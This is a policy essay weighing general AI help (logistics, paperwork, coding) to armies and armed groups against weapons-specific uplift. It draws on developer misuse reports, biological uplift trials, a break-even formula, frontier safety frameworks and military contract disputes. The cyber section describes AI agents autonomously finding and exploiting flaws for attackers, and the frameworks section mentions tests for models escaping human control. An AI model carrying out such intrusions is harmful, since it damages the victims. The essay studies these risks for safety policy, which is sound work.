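Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* stressed skill over materiel. His later book, *Nonstate Warfare*, argues that armed groups and regular armies are not intrinsically different, and that many armed groups now fight more conventionally than many state armies. He argues that whether a group learns to fight like a regular army depends on its internal politics, mainly how mature its institutions are and how much it has at stake in the war.

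Conventional fighting requires a lot of trust. Small units have to spread out where no commander can watch them, hold their positions and rely on other units for covering fire. A group made up of rival factions will struggle to do this, since each faction may suspect that the others will save themselves. Members who would lose little from defeat also have less reason to take the risk.

If Biddle is right, AI help with logistics and administration won't turn a loose militia into an army. He treats institutions as more or less fixed over a few decades, because they can take a century or more to change. A model could draft a militia's orders in minutes, but it could not make one faction obey another's commander. A group with strong institutions could gain much more from the same tool.

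A reviewer in the Indian magazine Open pointed out that most Indian rebel groups lack the stakes and the coherence that the theory requires. Only the Maoists have moved towards conventional methods, and only in some respects. The groups that could benefit most from better staff work may therefore be a minority.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and trained scientists, but still failed at much of its weapons work. It is best known for releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed more than a dozen people. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) note in *Aum Shinrikyo* that its earlier attempts are less well known.

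According to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, the cult's biological programme was the most extensive found outside a government. It achieved very little. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that nobody noticed the cult's attacks in 1990 and that another in 1993 injured no people. The cult's chemical programme was more successful.

Shapiro and Siegel list Aum among the groups whose paperwork looked much like an ordinary organisation's, so a shortage of clerks does not explain these failures. Aum's scientists were short of sleep, badly fed and regularly on LSD, and they worked for paranoid leaders who kept getting distracted by other projects. The scientists also made technical mistakes, some probably because of these conditions.

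Better scheduling or bookkeeping would have done little to fix any of this. Expert advice on the technical mistakes might have helped, but that would be weapons-specific help, which researchers now study in uplift trials. Even good advice can fail in a group like Aum if nobody dares tell the leader his project isn't working. Still, Bleek found that repeated failure did not deter the cult, so a group with enough money may get many chances to correct its errors.

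### Performance reviews for propagandists

The best public evidence of how secret organisations use AI comes from the reports AI developers publish on some of the accounts they ban. Few of the cases involve armed groups. Most involve criminals or people who seem to work for a government, but like armed groups, they have to supervise staff and hide what they do.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a probably Chinese network that used ChatGPT to write fake social media comments. The network also used it to write what looked like an internal performance review, which described how the staff had built and run the operation, including logging in to each account to check that it worked. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that another Chinese operation used the chatbot to write marketing material about its own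 work.

The same report and later ones describe more office work of this kind:

| Users | Office work they gave to ChatGPT | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Job fraudsters whose methods resembled North Korean schemes | Tools to track job applications, messages about pay | June 2025 |
| A romance scam network in Cambodia | Daily reports, accounts, staff performance, translation between supervisors and workers | February 2026 |
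| A person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Status reports on campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians | February 2026 |
| A probable Chinese contractor for provincial governments | Work reports, data for spreadsheets | June 2026 |

The scam network used the model much as a legitimate sales company might. Its Chinese-speaking supervisors needed translations to manage Indonesian-speaking staff, and they tracked each department's results. Some workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

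The user linked to Chinese law enforcement first asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. A couple of weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. From this user's reports, OpenAI learned of a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

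OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) similarly states that the contractor's staff used ChatGPT to edit work reports on how they tried to avoid detection by social media companies.

Better paperwork did not make these campaigns popular. The YouTube videos attacking Takaichi had single-digit view counts, and most of the contractor's posts got little or no response. The model could write posts in seconds, but gaining followers took longer. In a Russian case, OpenAI traced six posts that a user had generated with a single prompt. One, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

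The evidence that AI can replace skilled staff is stronger for programming. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that a single consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to build a surveillance system that collects mobile phone data. A government that would once have needed a team of programmers, any of whom might reveal the project, now needs to trust far fewer people.

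Hacking has changed in a similar way, and AI-assisted cyberattacks have risen sharply. In October 2025, OpenAI saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year before. Help with hacking counts as help on weapons, but these campaigns show how much skilled labour a model can now replace.

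### Who gets caught

The companies' reports are not a fair sample. Anthropic writes that its cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also sees only what people do with its own models, and users who tell the model they are scammers are much easier to find than those who don't. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched.

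In August 2025 Anthropic suggested that its misuse cases probably reflected patterns across all the leading models. That may be true of the misuse that companies detect, but it is harder to know whether it is true of misuse they don't detect.

This bias probably affects general uplift more than weapons-specific uplift. A request for help with malware can look suspicious on its own, but a militia's request to total the salaries of 40 employees looks the same as one from a small business. OpenAI noticed the performance review because the accounts that wrote it were also producing propaganda. If an armed group used a separate account only for payroll, the company might never find out. The small number of armed groups in the reports is therefore weak evidence that such groups don't use AI for office work.

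### Fewer clerks, more logs

An armed group that uses an AI model for office work needs fewer clerks, so it has fewer people who might steal, defect or be arrested. Suppose ten people handle a group's records, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of leaking them. The chance that at least one person leaks them in a given year is 40 percent. If a model replaces seven of the ten, the chance falls to 14 percent.

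But the company that runs the model may also discover the group. In this example, the group is worse off than before if the company has more than about a 30 percent chance per year of exposing it. Exposure by the company may also do the group more harm, since a clerk may know only one sector's accounts while a model's logs can cover the whole organisation. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about the job fraudsters, who had probably built AI into every step to save effort. This let OpenAI see how each step worked and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

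Some groups can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operations that ran models this way. The files then stay with the group, and a raid can still find them, as happened at Sinjar.

AI also doesn't resolve most of Shapiro's dilemma. Leaders want records because they can't see what their members do, and using a model doesn't change that. A model can flag missing vouchers or contradictory reports, but a dishonest member can use the same model to write a convincing expense report, so leaders may come to trust written reports less.

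Governments can also use AI to read captured documents. When Shapiro and Siegel wrote in 2012, the US military's database held more than a million of them, only about a quarter fully translated. Johnston and colleagues note that such documents are valuable in operations, but only for a short time. A list of safe houses, for example, is worthless once everyone has moved out. If a model can translate the list on the night of the raid, keeping such a list becomes much more dangerous for an armed group.

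## General help and weapons help compared

Armed groups in hiding can't safely make much use of better paperwork, so the case for general help depends mainly on armies. Armies have large support workforces and already use AI widely, so small savings can add up to a stronger force, even if nobody could trace a particular victory to them.

The Freethink essay *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* goes further and argues that AI is making military analysis a cheap commodity, so that an army can have as many analysts as it can afford to run. But most of its military examples are about faster strikes, such as an American exercise in which operators approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. Choosing targets is weapons-specific work, so these examples show little about supply or administration.

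The case for worrying more about weapons-specific help rests on rare events. Most people who ask a model about weapons never build a weapon, but one successful attack with a contagious disease could kill more people than a year of war. The change can also be abrupt, because good advice might give a small group its first working weapon, whereas better schedules make an army only slightly stronger.

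Refusing such requests usually does little harm to other users, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a bomb. Biology is an exception, since vaccine research and weapons research can require the same advice. Anthropic reported five worrying biology cases in September 2026. The users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026).

### A break-even calculation

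A simple formula can compare the two kinds of help. Let *H* be the number of people who die in wars each year, and *g* the fraction by which general help raises that number. Let *L* be the number of people a successful mass-casualty attack would kill, and Δ*p* the amount by which weapons help raises the yearly chance of such an attack. General help then adds *gH* deaths a year, and weapons help adds Δ*p* × *L* expected deaths. The two are equal when

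Δ*p* = *gH*/*L*

Suppose that *H* is 100,000, *g* is 1 percent and *L* is 1 million. Each kind of help then adds 1,000 deaths a year if Δ*p* is 0.1 percentage points, or one extra attack every thousand years. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result changes a lot when they do:

| | *H* | *g* | *L* | Break-even Δ*p* | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100,000 | 1% | 1 million | 0.1 points | 1,000 years |
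| More war deaths | 250,000 | 1% | 1 million | 0.25 points | 400 years |
| Smaller effect on war | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.01 points | 10,000 years |
| Smaller attack | 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 1 point | 100 years |
| Larger attack | 100,000 | 1% | 10 million | 0.01 points | 10,000 years |

A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold, so the comparison depends most on the least certain inputs. *H* is the most certain. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its conflict data, reports that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The year was unusually bloody, but *H* is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. *L* could easily be wrong by that much, and nobody has measured *g*.

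### Stronger armies and more deaths

It would be a mistake to estimate *g* from how much stronger an army becomes. The number of deaths in a war is the number per month multiplied by the number of months, and better supply can change both. Suppose it lets the armies fight harder, so that 10 percent more people die each month:

| Effect on the length of the war | Change in total deaths (*g*) |
|---|---|
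| 20% shorter | −12% |
| None | +10% |
| 20% longer | +32% |

Better logistics might shorten a war by helping an attacker win quickly, or lengthen it by helping a defender hold out for another year. They can also prevent a war, if an attacker sees that the defender could bring in reinforcements within days. But a government that trusts its planning software might start a war it would otherwise have thought impossible to supply.

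It also matters which side gets the help. One-sided violence against civilians killed about 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before. Uppsala University attributes the high figure mainly to massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after a paramilitary force captured it. Better supplies might have helped the defenders prevent those massacres, or helped the attackers carry them out sooner.

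Some benefits would not appear in *H*. Better scheduling can also get food to a besieged town, but Uppsala's total includes deaths from violence, not starvation.

Averaged over all wars, *g* could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero. If it is zero or negative, weapons help adds more expected deaths than general help, however small Δ*p* is. General help could still have more effect on who wins.

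The same uncertainty applies to help with ordinary weapons. More accurate missiles might shorten a war or prolong it, so their effect belongs in a calculation like the one for *g*. The *L* side of the formula suits only weapons that can kill very large numbers of people at once.

### Trials of biological help

Biological weapons are the best studied of these weapons. An *uplift trial* compares people who work with an AI model, such as a large language model (LLM), with people who work without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of people on computer-based problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty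 and colleagues, 2026) describes people writing plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks as part of a safety test for Amazon.

| | Participants | Work | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems taking up to 13 hours | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
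| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training, 139 of them in biology | Written plans, graded by experts | No material uplift |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 on tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Only nine people finished all the core tasks, four with AI and five without, which was too few to measure the difference precisely. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

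People with AI did get further through most of the work. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text cannot teach. Another is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with them.

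The computer-based trial found a much larger effect. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so better users might have gained more.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained biologists are more likely than novices to succeed, but no published trial seems to have tested them in a laboratory.

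Amazon's study counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least 10 percent of its scale, the difference was statistically significant, and both held for people writing a plan from scratch and for people improving an old one. Only uplift on radiological weapons met this standard. Such a strict rule could miss real uplift that helps with just one of the two tasks. Amazon then added training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits in a second test. Experts judged how likely the plans were to succeed, but nobody carried them out.

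Other developers have judged the risk differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's small trials in 2025 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, instead of with a search engine. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. The comparison can help determine whether one more model adds to the risk, but not how much risk existing models have already added.

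### From trials to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate from trial results the risk that a single person or very small group would cause an epidemic. He assumed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower figures.

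Two surveys asked about any human-caused outbreak above a certain size, including accidents. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The table below uses each estimate to calculate the rise in war deaths that would do equal harm, with *H* at the 2025 figure of 244,600:

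| Estimate | Yearly risk before and after the assumed AI progress | Matching *g* if 100,000 die | Matching *g* if 2.5 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Survey of 46 experts | 0.3% → 1.5% | 0.5% | 12% |

The lower death toll is the minimum in both surveys, though Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The higher toll is Righetti's central estimate, in a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

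The estimates of Δ*p* range threefold, from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, while the two death tolls differ by a factor of 25. The weapons side of the comparison therefore depends more on how many people an attack would kill than on which group of forecasters is right about its probability.

Righetti's scenario rests on the assumption that AI helps people much more than it did in the laboratory trial. The 0.7 percent estimate rests on a similar assumption, because Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. When the forecasters learned the real results, their median estimate of the yearly risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected only 7 percent of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

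The survey of 46 experts instead assumed that the models themselves had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A model could match the virologists without helping novices much in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of this kind, so part of the assumption may already be true.

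Central estimates can also understate the expected harm. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths appears to be the median of many simulations, whose results mostly lie between 1,200 and 305,000. Expected harm is the mean, which a few very bad outcomes can pull far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the mean is roughly 40,000 to 80,000.

So general help would do more harm than this kind of weapons help if it raised war deaths by several percent, or by much less if the attacks would be relatively small. This requires *g* to be positive, which nobody has shown. The result depends on the sign of *g* and the size of *L*.

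### When coding skill is the weapon

In computer attacks, the general skill and the weapons skill are largely the same. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

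The attackers used programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion by itself. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the programs gave a typical attacker no new capability. It still called the result an "uplift", because the programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Similarly, AI gives a supply office more labour rather than a new kind of weapon.

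A person using AI to carry out a cyberattack may need very little skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, and after 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI, some using older models that anyone can obtain.

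The NCSC thought that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. But models are improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built.

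The break-even formula fits these attacks badly. They happen so often that analysts can count them instead of guessing at a probability, and they mostly cause outages and stolen data rather than deaths, so a comparison that counts only deaths would miss most of the damage.

### When the two kinds of help multiply

The formula also treats the two kinds of help as separate, although a weapons project needs both. Somebody has to buy the equipment, hire the staff and make sure that everything arrives in the right order. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of solving the technical problems and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of organising the rest:

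| Chance of solving the technical problems | Chance of success if organising works 20% of the time | If organising works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% |

Doubling either chance adds two percentage points, and doubling both adds six. Two of those six points arise only when both chances are doubled, and there is no obvious way to credit them to either kind of help.

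This argument is weaker when a group has almost no chance of solving the technical problems, because better organisation then gains it almost nothing. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed even though the group had money, staff and offices.

Research on attack plans gives some support to treating technical and operational help separately. Righetti set one threshold for help in the laboratory and another for help with operations, and his estimate of 14,000 deaths assumes that AI passes both. Gupta and colleagues found that a model's effects on technical and operational quality often differed. For chemical weapons, they found no technical uplift, but help with improving the operational side of existing plans came close to their limit. However, their operational scores covered avoiding the police as well as purchasing and schedules.

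Coding help can also extend to biology. Some developers publish only part of the method behind an AI tool for biological research, to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding models can recreate such tools from the published part. If they can, withholding the rest gives less protection, even though the models supply only programming.

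A state that already knows how to make artillery shells may be short of parts, machine operators or factory space. General help that eases these shortages lets it make more weapons, even if the AI gives no advice about weapons.

### Large states, small states and armed groups

A large state probably gains more military strength from general help than from advice on particular weapons. AI could help its hundreds of thousands of support workers, and the state can already hire weapons specialists. If it lacks biological weapons, the reason is more likely to be a political decision than a shortage of knowledge. This judgement rests on the size of the workforce, since nobody has shown that office or supply AI changed the result of a war. The main reason for doubt is that an army at war may gain more from finding targets than from better schedules. Ukraine and Russia have raced to use AI for targeting.

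Whether general help or weapons help is more useful to a small state depends on whether it is short of planners or engineers. A country that fights close to its own depots may need drones more than transport schedules, while one that sends troops abroad may have no staff able to plan the move. Programming help is useful to both, because the same few people can use it to repair a supply database and later a drone's guidance software.

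Depending on a foreign AI company also makes a military vulnerable. Freethink compares this dependence to replacing a military's whole management team with foreign software. More immediately, the company or its government could cut off access during a war. A small state can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. But it would then need people to maintain the system and may have to accept a weaker model.

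For armed groups, weapons-specific help adds more to expected harm than general help does. General help could still make a large difference to a group that governs territory and runs factories, as the Islamic State did in Mosul. Laboratory evidence does not yet show that AI can guide novices through every step of making a biological weapon, so the concern about weapons help rests mostly on how many people one success could kill and how quickly the models are improving.

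Most armed groups have never tried to start an epidemic. AI is more likely to help them with hacking, which needs no laboratory and which cheap models can already do.

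## What capability evaluations cover and what their results can change

Developers test their leading models for help with hacking, biological weapons and a few other dangers. Their frontier safety frameworks set a threshold for each of these abilities, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

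### What the frameworks track

The table compares three companies' rules with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The companies' documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was still using its 2025 version in September 2026. OpenAI explains how it meets the EU code in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

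| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control |
| Manipulating people | No | No | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes |
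| Weapons research in general | Named but not tested | No | No | No |
| Logistics and administration | No | No | No | No |

None of the four covers logistics, administration or the conventional strength of an army. Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess than in the other fields. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers sooner.

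Some tests measure general abilities to judge the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model can reliably complete complex software projects from start to finish. A model that can do this could also write supply software, but the test doesn't measure how much that software would help a supply office.

### Why the developers chose these thresholds

The companies concentrate on very large harms, mostly sudden ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The document it wrote for regulators uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Better military logistics could contribute to far more than 50 deaths, but those deaths would be spread over a whole war, and nobody could attribute them to one incident.

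OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI has not published a judgement on logistics, but the criteria are clear enough to apply:

| The risk must be | A novice makes a known biological weapon | An army plans its supplies faster |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, though better supply can also save lives |
| Measurable | Partly, since laboratory trials are slow and costly | Partly, since few people have tried |
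| Severe | Yes | Yes, in a large war |
| Net new, compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, for most novices | Mostly no, since armies already had planning software |
| Instantaneous or impossible to remedy | Yes | No, since the gain builds up slowly and the enemy can respond |

Logistics fits the last two criteria poorly. It would more easily meet the fourth if the user were a small state that had no planning software in 2021, or if the model could do work that no earlier program could.

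Developers disagree about whether to track other slow, diffuse harms. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria, and said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, although it calls the research "nascent" and may change the threshold substantially. A developer could therefore add a threshold for logistics to a framework of this kind.

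The frameworks also differ in which users they cover. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns people with low to medium resources. Anthropic has one biological threshold for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree and another for well-funded teams that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, so developers have considered states as users. But a large army's supply command is much better funded than any of these groups, and such organisations benefit most from general help.

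### How a test result changes a decision

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level for hacking. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

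The framework calls for halting further development at this level until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower response. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that training on hold, and stopped many Astra experiments until it could move them to more secure computers. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. Both the test result and a separate security incident contributed to these decisions.

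OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections against hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). After this 27-day process, ordinary users could use the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released.

This kind of rule suits weapons because the dangerous knowledge is fairly narrow. A developer can block instructions for spreading a nerve agent and still sell help with essays, accounts and most chemistry, so a strict rule loses it little business. Hacking is a harder case, but a developer can at least refuse requests to attack someone else's network.

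### The objection that no safeguard could follow

The main objection to testing for general help is that the result could not change anything. If a test showed that a new model could halve the time an army needs to plan a deployment, the developer could not remove that ability without also taking it away from shipping companies and relief agencies, and it could not filter the requests either.

Suppose that one in 10,000 scheduling requests comes from a hostile army, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of those requests and 1 percent of all others. It would block about 105 innocent requests for every hostile one. If the army stopped using words such as "brigade", the filter could not distinguish its requests from the others and would block only 1 percent of them. It would then block about 10,000 innocent requests for every hostile one.

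This is a good argument against refusals, but developers have other safeguards. AI research is also a general skill, and nobody expects a model to refuse help with machine learning, yet OpenAI has a capability threshold for AI research. When a model can help each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, OpenAI must protect the model better against theft. The threshold doesn't require OpenAI to change what the model does for customers.

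The same safeguard would add little for logistics. A leading model probably already needs strong protection because of its hacking ability, and an army has no reason to steal a model it can rent. To answer the objection, a test would have to inform some other decision, such as who may use the model, where, and on what terms.

### Access and monitoring

Both OpenAI and Anthropic already use access rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI lists "trust-based access", giving a model only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. Anthropic's October 2024 plan is to vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work, and to relax some safeguards for those who pass (Anthropic, 2026). These schemes suit biology and hacking because the public can still use the model's other abilities.

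For logistics, restricting the services around the model would be more practical. The American transport command built its wartime apps in days because Palantir's Maven platform had already connected the data. An ordinary chatbot rented by a foreign army doesn't come with that army's data connected. A supplier could decline to connect its model to the army's databases, to install it on a classified network or to send engineers. The army could still do this work itself, but more slowly.

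A company monitoring the use of its model would learn very little from a single request to schedule trucks. But a large headquarters might send thousands of requests a day from a few network addresses, upload equipment lists with unit names, and pay from a government account. A company that wanted to know whether a foreign army was using its model could look for accounts with this pattern instead of suspicious questions. This would work better against a careless ministry than against one that buys access through several small firms.

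### Contract terms and regional limits

A usage policy can rule out general help to armies. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses, a phrase broad enough to include an army's supply planning. OpenAI then dropped the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons.

Terms like these are hard to enforce once people can download a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. One use Meta described, an Oracle project to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, is general help. The same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early Llama model for military use without Meta's permission.

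An AI company can enforce regional limits with less knowledge of what a customer is doing. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. One reason it gave was that such companies could build applications that eventually serve a hostile military. Because the rule depends on who owns the customer, it covers general help as well as weapons help. It also excludes many companies that have no connection to a military.

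In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because China could use them to improve its military "decision making, planning, and logistics". The US government has changed the rules several times since, and their effect on Chinese logistics is unknown. Still, the rules show that concern about general help such as logistics can lead to a safeguard. Their drawback is that they also deny the chips to Chinese hospitals and freight companies.

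### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contract terms can also put a developer in conflict with its own government. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, despite Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

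Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can learn by combining scattered data about people. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

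The two sides agreed about almost everything else, and they never disputed the use of AI for logistics and office work. In his statement, Amodei said national security agencies were already using Claude for work that included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also accepted partly autonomous weapons of the kind Ukraine uses.

Military offices had to do without Claude, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A developer acting alone can refuse a particular use, but it can do little to keep general help from a government with several other suppliers.

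### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is harder to control because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model later. The developer has most of its options before release, when it can leave material out of the training data or delay publication.

Leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data may remove only part of its hacking ability, because much of that ability comes from being good at programming. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30 percent on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90 percent with the material and 80 percent without it. Leaving out the material takes away 10 of the 60 points the new model would have gained. It also doubles the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent, which could matter in an attack where every step has to work. But the new model still hacks far better than the previous one, and anyone who downloads it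 can train it on the missing material.

Removing documents from the training data would work even less well for logistics. A developer can at least identify documents about breaking into computers, but a model trained without documents about military supply could still learn to schedule trucks from documents about airlines and warehouses, which use the same methods.

Delaying publication could keep an ability from becoming widely available for a while, as long as nobody else publishes an equally good model. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, that delay is short compared with the time armies need to adopt such tools. The Pentagon's tests of the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, its program for predicting shortages, will take at least 14 months. An army that loses access to the best closed model could use an open one instead and end up a few months behind,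 though it would have to do without the supplier's engineers. The delay would matter more in the first weeks of a war, to an army that has already connected its software and only needs to swap in a better model.

Developers' rules take account of what other developers do. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is safe, and may approve publishing a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because it feared that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". These arguments are stronger for logistics, because every good general model has some ability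 to help with it.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supply planner built only for an army is therefore exempt. If the same company also sells the planner to civilian ports, the act covers it but still doesn't restrict the army's use. The exemption makes a bigger difference in personnel offices, because the act classes software that ranks job applicants for civilian employers as high-risk, with duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The act imposes none of these duties on a recruiting system made only for an army.

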